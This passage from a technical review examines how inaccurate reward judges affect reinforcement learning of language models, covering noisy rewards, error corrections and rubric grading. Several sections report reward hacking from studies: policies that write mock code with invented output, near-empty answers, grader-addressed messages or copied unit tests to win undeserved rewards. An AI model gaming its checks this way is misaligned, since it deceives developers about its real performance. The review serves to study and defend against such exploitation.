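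The gap depends on the type of error as well as on J. For the two settings with a J of 0.3, at a solve rate of 12.8%, the gap formula gives about 1.6 for the judge that makes only false negatives and 0.7 for the one that makes only false positives. The order reverses when the solve rate is above 50%. At the same J, false positives should therefore slow learning more than false negatives on hard prompts, and less on easy ones.

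The collapse at −0.1 was much faster than expected from the formula, since the gap there is only about −0.2. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the policy got worse, it may have written more answers that exceeded the length limit. The software gave those answers a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

Two other sets of experiments appear to disagree about how much harm random errors do. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions when training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, which leaves a J of 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With rewards flipped for half the questions, it didn't learn, as the equation predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped for only 30% of the questions, where J is 0.4 and learning should only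 have been slower.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found larger losses when they flipped individual verdicts on school mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi put the losses at 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Qwen3-0.6B finished at 74.3% with accurate rewards, 69.4% with a J of 0.7 and 48.4% with a J of 0.1. Llama-3.2-1B finished at 65.7% with accurate rewards and 35.0% with a J of 0.1.

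### Why the losses differ so much

The training budget is part of the explanation. Researchers usually compare runs after a fixed number of steps, so a policy that is only learning more slowly ends with a lower score. A low J reduces the final score slightly if the clean run levelled off long before the end, and much more if it was still improving.

A penalty for leaving the original policy can lower the endpoint as well. The penalty pulls the solve rate back towards its starting value, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis puts the balance at

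odds of a good answer = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty and the gap is the one at the final solve rate. With a starting solve rate of 20% and a β of 1, a perfect judge takes the policy to about 68%, while the judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3 takes it to about 40%. If β is 0.1, both end above 99.9%. The penalty can therefore account for a large loss only if it is strong, although the formula assumes that each round of training runs to completion, which real training does not do.

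GRPO normally uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a word's probability further once it has moved by more than about 20% since the samples were drawn. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points, so some of the reported damage may come from the lack of clipping.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows how clipping could have this effect. Suppose wrong verdicts are equally likely to push a word's probability up or down. Within the permitted range, these pushes cancel out on average. Outside it, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away and keeps those that bring it back. On average, this pulls the model towards the previous policy and limits how far random errors can move it.

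Another algorithm can be less sensitive to the same errors. *VIMPO* (2026) describes a method that uses rewards to train an estimate of how well an answer will turn out, then updates the policy from that estimate. With 25% of rewards flipped, both methods lost accuracy, but GRPO lost more than VIMPO, especially on competition mathematics. A wrong verdict probably does less damage when the policy learns from an estimate based on many verdicts.

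None of this explains why one model tolerates an error rate that makes another collapse. The learning equation represents a model only by its solve rate, so a developer can't safely assume that a result for Qwen will hold for Llama.

### Errors that affect a whole group

Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together, while El Mansouri and colleagues flipped them one at a time. Plesner and colleagues show that this difference matters even if the overall error rate is the same.

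If the judge reverses every verdict in a group, each sample's advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the expected advantage of every sample is

(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A

where A is its advantage under accurate rewards. A flip rate of 10% therefore keeps 80% of the signal. Most groups teach exactly the right lesson, and a few teach exactly the wrong one.

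Flipping single verdicts changes the order of samples within a group. Suppose one of eight samples is good. Accurate rewards give it an advantage of +2.65. With whole-group flips at a rate of 10%, its expected advantage is +2.12. With single flips at the same rate, the judge accepts at least one of the seven bad samples in 52% of groups. The good sample then shares the credit, so its expected advantage falls to +1.86.

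Single flips also create differences in reward between equally good samples. If all eight samples are good, an accurate judge gives them the same reward and the policy doesn't change. Reversing the whole group also leaves the rewards equal, so it has no effect. But with single flips at 10%, there is a 57% chance that the judge rejects at least one sample. A lone rejected sample gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the rest. Groups of all good samples become common as the policy improves, so single flips waste more and more of the training.

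Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of error on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and they flipped 10% of the test results for each kind of error. The figures are final rewards on 90 held-out problems, scored by running the tests.

| Results flipped together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (accurate rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
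| All tests for all programs in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all programs in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Judge errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors on individual programs, as expected from the arithmetic. But most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

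They also did more runs with Qwen3-8B, varying the share of groups in which every verdict was flipped. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward was 0.890 with accurate verdicts, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50% it was 0.355 and varied greatly between runs. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points, and the study's September 2026 revision does not claim a general threshold below which errors are harmless. In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B peaked at about 60% with flip rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, but each rate was tested in only one run.

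These experiments also can't settle whether false positives or false negatives are worse. For each group of programs, Plesner and colleagues randomly decided whether to turn failures into passes and, separately, whether to turn passes into failures. If only one of the two happened, every program got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. If both happened, every reward in the group was reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how likely these outcomes are, so the design can't detect a difference. In the revised paper, they accordingly express no preference between precision and recall.

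Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt recurred. A judge that misinterprets a particular prompt will probably make the same mistake each time, so its later verdicts on that prompt would be much less likely to be correct than in these tests.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a method from research on mislabelled training data:

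corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, an accepted sample gets a reward of 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. A good sample then averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect judge would give.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division, as in the Dr. GRPO variant, or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the corrected rewards alone and 77.9% when they also replaced the standard deviation. Accurate rewards gave 78.4%.

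With Dr. GRPO and error rates of 20% and 30%, the correction raised the same model's accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6%, about halfway to the 74.3% it reached with accurate rewards. With error rates of 40% and 50%, the correction raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%, but most of the loss remained.

If the error rates are the same for every prompt and advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. It doesn't make any individual verdict more accurate. The scaling strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty for leaving the original policy, but it amplifies the random variation along with the signal. The stronger rewards may explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with accurate ones (65.7%), in which case scaling up the accurate rewards might have helped too. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that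 the correction acts as a form of regularisation.

They also estimated the error rates of real reward models and corrected for them. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting for this raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains were at most 1.5 points on programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of bad programs.

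The uncorrected results show that J does not always predict how well a policy learns from a real judge. The estimated J was 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.46 for another reward model, yet both policies learned less from AceMath-7B-RM. Its errors may not have been random. The estimates of J may also be inaccurate, because the researchers measured the error rates partly on correct answers that they had altered to be wrong, and these could be harder or easier to detect than a policy's own mistakes.

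### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

Correcting for judge errors can fail completely when the errors follow a pattern, even if the developer knows exactly how common they are. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an accurate checker with a wrong answer key. Shao and colleagues (2025) had built the key from wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to mathematics problems, and used it as the training labels. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would reward the same wrong answers.

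Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. They removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

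The model trained on these labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from the right ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original, so training had reinforced its mistakes at the expense of correct answers the original could sometimes find.

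They then tried five modified versions of GRPO on an equal mix of wrong and correct labels. One version used a correction method by Cai and colleagues (2025) and was given the true error rate. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels.

The learning equation shows why knowing the average error rate doesn't help here. Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the checker rejects every correct sample and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J on this problem is −0.5. On a correctly labelled problem, J is 1. A correction based on the average rescales both signals but can't reverse the negative one. Reversing it would require knowing which labels are wrong.

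When Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question, J also became negative on that question. But flipping them rewards every wrong answer equally, and the policy's wrong answers may have little in common. A label that matches the policy's most common wrong answer concentrates the reward on that one answer. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Zhu and Kang still criticise random flips as unlike the errors of real rule-based checkers.

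*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the most frequent wrong answer among 96 samples as the label. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the labels were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but generalised poorly. Zhu and Kang's result is a reason to be cautious about the Qwen gains, since a model can improve on its starting point and still perform much worse than it would with correct labels.

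Mistakes by human annotators do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Cai and colleagues' method gave no consistent improvement here either.

### Why coin-toss rewards sometimes help

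Shao and colleagues found large gains on MATH-500 when they trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a coin toss deciding every reward, even though J is then zero and the policy should not improve. Several other model families did not show these gains, and ordinary Llama models got worse.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. If clipping lets a word's probability rise by at most a fifth in one update, a word at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a word at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random updates would then favour answers that the model already tends to give, and Qwen's usual answers to these problems are often right.

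Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because small changes in a constant direction can have more effect than larger ones that cancel out. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, but accuracy could rise whether variety increased or decreased.

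A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch the model into recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it is trying to show.

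Chen and colleagues found that contamination alone doesn't produce the gains. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have seen the same problems, but it did not improve in the same way. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did improve. In a run without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply after training became unstable. With clipping, it improved without collapsing. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation, because both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues note.

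They prefer an explanation based on the model's strength. On harder competition problems, training on coin-toss rewards produced little meaningful change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but early gains in two stronger models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well it can already do the task, and that contamination alone does not explain this tolerance.

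Chen and colleagues support this by calculating how much useful signal is lost when coin tosses replace accurate rewards. In a group of 16 samples with 8 correct, accurate rewards minus the group mean add up to 4 for the correct samples. With 14 correct, they add up to 1.75. Coin tosses remove all of this signal on average, so a strong model loses less. That may explain why its training is more stable, but it doesn't explain a gain, since coin tosses give no average push towards correct answers in either case.

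The gains may also be less general than they appeared. Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They blamed details of the algorithms and the evaluation. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, rewards with a J of zero raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Coin-toss rewards carry no information, so any gains from them must have another cause. If a Qwen model improves under a new judge, the developer should compare the improvement with what the same model gains from coin tosses or from rewards for formatting alone. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, labels based on the model's own mistakes failed that comparison.

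## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger the judge's errors?

The policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but errors that depend on a feature of the text, such as its layout, can create a feedback loop. Training makes the rewarded feature more common, so a larger share of the policy's bad samples have it, and the judge's false-positive rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

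Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good lease summaries, 10% of bad ones without tidy headings and all bad ones with them. If a tenth of the bad summaries have tidy headings before training, the judge's false-positive rate is 19% and J is 0.71. If training raises that share to half, the false-positive rate rises to 55% and J falls to 0.35. At nine tenths, the rate is 91% and J is −0.01. A developer who tested the judge only before training would have only the 19% and 0.71 figures.

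The rate can also rise without such a loop, because a stronger policy's mistakes can be harder to detect, as happened when GPT-4o-mini judged small and large Qwen models. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Neither comparison shows how fast the rate would change during training.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

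Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise exact checker to see how far a policy can learn to trigger them. The models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, so a program could measure true accuracy at every step. Two models were each trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using new problems each time. The table shows how often a single attempt at a new problem was correct after training (pass@1). Before training, the figures were 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

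| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
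| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcome a *delay* if accuracy lags behind the error-free run but ends close to it, a *plateau* if accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level, and a *collapse* if it eventually falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. The pattern was the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

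Systematic false negatives did little damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A policy can avoid such errors only if it has another way to express a correct answer, so if a judge rejects everything on some subject, the policy learns nothing about it.

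Accepting near misses stalled training in a different way. The false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps because the models learned to get close to the right answer. Nearly every sample in a group then earned the same reward, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from.

Accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, halved the range of accepted errors and lowered the checker's initial false-positive rate. Accuracy still ended up worse than when it accepted both, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

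### Why one word was worse than another

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models answered differently with each. With "Certainly", they began with the word and then worked through the sum as before. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and then invented its output.

Training can only make ways of answering more or less common. At the start, working through the sum earned a reward about one time in five, while mock code with an invented result earned it every time. The policy therefore switched to mock code and stopped working through the sums, and its accuracy disappeared. J was never negative during this run, because the checker accepted every correct answer. The rule that learning continues while J is positive doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on the sample's content.

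With "Certainly", the reward stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones once nearly every answer contained the word, but nothing pushed the policy away from correct arithmetic. Qwen's improvement from 20.6% to 64.3% overstates what it learned, because it already scored 53.3% before training when sampled at a lower temperature. It also kept its underlying ability, solving 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after error-free training and 4.0% after the "python" run.

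Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the samples that contain t

Here A* is the advantage a sample would get from a perfect checker. In a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones, each correct answer has an A* of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in three correct answers and one wrong one, C(t) is +0.5. C(t) is positive when samples with the trigger are better than average and negative when they are worse.

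To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. Four of the phrases show the main possibilities.

| Phrase | Share of samples before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
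| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. One of these, "Reason step by", came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive value tended to cause a plateau even when they were rarer, because they spread along with the correct answers that contained them. Rarer phrases with a negative value mostly died out, because the model found correct answers without them and those answers earned the reward too.

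All the phrases occurred in 5–15% of the original samples, so the experiment is weak evidence about much rarer triggers. Egashira and colleagues also started from a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python", and training went much as it did with an accurate checker. It did worse than the base models when the checker made some of the other errors. It could already get close to the right answer, and its accuracy usually collapsed when the checker accepted near misses.

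A trigger can also be too hard to hit. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exception was a range near 300 tokens, roughly the length at which the model's answers settled anyway.

The damage also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. Correct answers still earned the reward every time, so they kept an advantage. When "python" earned the reward 50% of the time, the models stopped exploiting it.

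### Predicting which error the policy will find

A real judge can have many flaws, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which of them a policy will reach. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine two measurements taken before training:

exposure = (share of the policy's samples with the pattern) × (judge's false-positive rate on the pattern)

Multiplying this by the number of samples per training step gives the expected number of rewarded samples with that pattern.

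Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with the judge's verdict as the only reward, and tested seven judges. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as near-empty answers, random text, bare claims to be correct and messages addressed to the grader. On its own, the policy produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 samples, so they fine-tuned it on data in which each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares among the kinds across three versions of the policy, so that the frequency of each kind did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

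A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the policy's most common pattern in only two.

Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate alone is smaller when measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. The AUROC was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate. The judge's false-positive rate is therefore good at separating dangerous patterns from harmless ones, while its overall accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.379, was no use for this. Adding the policy's behavior mainly helps to predict which dangerous pattern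 will be exploited first.

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components would rank them differently. In every run, exposure correctly identified the pattern that was exploited first. One of these runs, which used 256 samples per step, illustrates the calculation.

| Pattern | Share of samples | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
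|---|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answer | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
| Opening phrase with no work after it | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The policy began exploiting near-empty answers at step 40. A formula fitted to the earlier runs had predicted step 62, with a range of 33 to 117. The formula estimates the number of steps before exploitation as roughly 280 divided by the expected rewards per step, so doubling the expected rewards per step about halves the time. In the main runs, the policy never began exploiting a pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step, although training lasted only 300 steps.

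Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In the same run, the opening phrase began to spread rapidly at step 50 and had replaced near-empty answers by the end. A pattern becomes more common if the judge accepts it more often than the average sample in its group. Once near-empty answers filled most groups, the average acceptance rate moved towards 69%, well below the opening phrase's 86%. Fixing the flaw with the highest exposure may therefore only change which flaw the policy exploits. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, another began to spread rapidly 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

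### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Part of the reason is that a false positive gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts little else in its group, as with the harder lease in the first section. In a group of eight where the judge accepts k samples, each accepted sample gets an advantage of

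A = √(7 × (1 − k/8) / k)

| Samples accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 |

(A lone accepted sample got 2.65 in the lease example because that calculation used a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

On an easy problem where six honest answers are correct, a worthless answer that fools the judge is the seventh accepted and gets an advantage of only 0.35, compared with 2.47 when it is the only one accepted. In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the samples on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

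The rejected exploits also matter. If a judge accepts a pattern half the time, the pattern beats an average acceptance rate of 20% on hard problems but falls short of 64% on easy ones. Training then makes it more common on the hard problems and less common on the easy ones. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a second score, which weights the pattern's frequency by its expected advantage:

score = frequency × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

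Here q is the share of all the policy's samples that the judge accepts. The AUROC rose to 0.993, mostly because this score was lower for patterns on easy problems that had high exposure but never became common.

These results have two limitations. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The policy had also learned the patterns from its fine-tuning data, and in three control runs without that data, it exploited nothing within 300 steps.

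Policies have found such flaws without this preparation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same short opening phrase. In another, by Li, Wu and Liu (2026), five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps.

### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that improving a judge's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. They started with rules that compare a final answer with an answer key. Answers the rules accepted were almost certainly correct, but the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, usually because of an unexpected format. These mistaken rejections were more common for stronger models, which solved problems with answers that were harder to compare.

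To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues sent every answer the rules rejected to a small language-model judge. In training Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the judge. On a fixed test set, it now recognised 62% of the correct answers the rules had missed, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

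Training with the fine-tuned judge produced a worse model. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while the reference reward, from GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or with long, meaningless text. Even its best checkpoint, from before the collapse, scored only 55.6. With the original judge, the two rewards never diverged.

In separate tests, the original judge accepted 21% of meaningless texts, compared with 11% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

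Lyu and colleagues tested both judges with the same starting policies, so any difference came from the judges. They measured how often each judge accepted the specific answers the policy was likely to write, instead of averaging over many variants. The fine-tuned judge accepted one near-empty answer 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

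The type of judge also seems to matter. Both of these judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also trained with one that gives only a verdict, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout. They think written reasoning gives irrelevant text more chances to affect the verdict. That is plausible, but the judges also differed in size and training data.

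### Flaws that policies did not exploit

Some flaws stay harmless even when the judge always rewards them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for eight runs in total.

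The policy exploited the bonus in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never learned to add blessings to the instruction-following answers or to use the format in the health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that each feature was too rare in its setting for the policy to find in time. The policy might have found them in a longer run.

To explain the timing, they compared how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and took off last, at steps 478 and 460. Blessings in health answers had a ratio of 1.02 and took off first. This resembles what Egashira and colleagues found with conditional advantage, since a feature that accompanies good answers spreads as the policy improves. But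 the evidence comes from six runs, and the order in which features took off didn't match their ratios perfectly.

Finding a feature and producing it reliably are separate problems. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the format also spread more slowly once the policy had found it. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

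When software tests contain errors, the policy may instead keep earning undeserved rewards without learning to seek them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between false positives caused by gaps in the tests and those an agent brings about, for example by finding the correct fix online. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied gaps in the tests for MBPP, the Python problems in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. One group of models trained with the original three or so tests per problem, and another with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

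With the original tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On problems it hadn't trained on, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests barely rose, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end. On close examination, about half of these programs were wrong, and most of the rest had failed because of faults in the larger set.

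Zhang also trained two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in undeserved rewards, though the test could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the problems where they did so more often tended to be the ones where undeserved rewards appeared in training (rank correlation 0.80).

One reason for the lack of growth is that correct and wrong programs that pass the same tests get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour either kind over the other. It favours wrong programs specifically only in groups where every passing program is wrong, and these made up 12% of the groups with any passing program. Another likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. On the problem that produced the most false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes the tests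 for one problem doesn't help with the next, so the policy had no general strategy to learn.

Policies do learn to trigger the judge's errors when a single trick works on every problem. *The Weakest Link* (2026) also tested a model on MBPP with the unit tests included in the prompt. After training with GRPO, the model passed 92.0% of the problems by copying those tests into its programs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* used puzzles that require a general rule, with a checker that tested only whether each example got the right label. Models trained with this checker took shortcuts instead of finding the rule. The shortcuts disappeared when the checker also required the answer to hold on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle.

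Zhang's result may also depend on the use of small models and short problems. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) made a similar comparison with agents that fix real software, training them on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original tests or strengthened ones. The agent trained with strengthened tests mastered fewer of the training tasks but did better on other tasks.

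## How do small judgement errors add up when answers are graded by rubric?

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The rubric has seven criteria, including recommending a safe dose for the first four hours, which has a weight of 5, and commenting on what one test result means, which has a weight of 2.

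The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met, so a wrong verdict changes it only by that criterion's share of the total weight. But reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages depends on how the samples in a group compare, and their rewards are often close.

Suppose a rubric for lease summaries has five criteria about the tenant's obligations, each with a weight of 3, and five about presentation, each with a weight of 1. The judge marks four summaries and makes one mistake. It credits Summary B for stating the notice period correctly, but the summary gives the wrong period.

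| Summary | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward given | Advantage given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.28 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.65 | −0.28 | 0.80 | +0.86 |
| C | 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.80 | +0.86 |
| D | 0.55 | −1.39 | 0.55 | −1.59 |

The judge got 39 of its 40 verdicts right, but the one error swapped A and B in the ranking and changed the sign of both their advantages. Training now makes B more likely and A, the better summary, less likely. C also loses more than a third of its advantage, although the judge made no mistakes in grading it.

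### When errors average out

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that a rubric reduces noise because independent errors on separate criteria average out. Whether this helps depends on how far apart the samples are. The table shows approximately how often a judge ranks two samples correctly if all criteria are weighted equally and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Criteria | Truly met by each sample | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
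|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 6 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| 40 | 28 and 24 | 84% | 7% | 8% |
| 40 | 25 and 24 | 54% | 14% | 31% |

A longer rubric makes the ranking more reliable if the better sample also meets more of the added criteria. If the samples still differ on only one criterion, the added ones only create more chances for error.

Samples from the same policy often differ on only a few criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every sample in a group. Only the remaining criteria affect the order of the samples. A judge's accuracy over all criteria can therefore be misleading in the same way as a global correlation, because most of the verdicts being scored don't affect the ranking.

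The judge, GPT-5.5, was also very consistent. When each verdict was repeated three times, only 1.27% differed from the consensus. If GPT-5.5's error rate is much higher than that, most of its errors must be ones it repeats, and asking again would not remove them.

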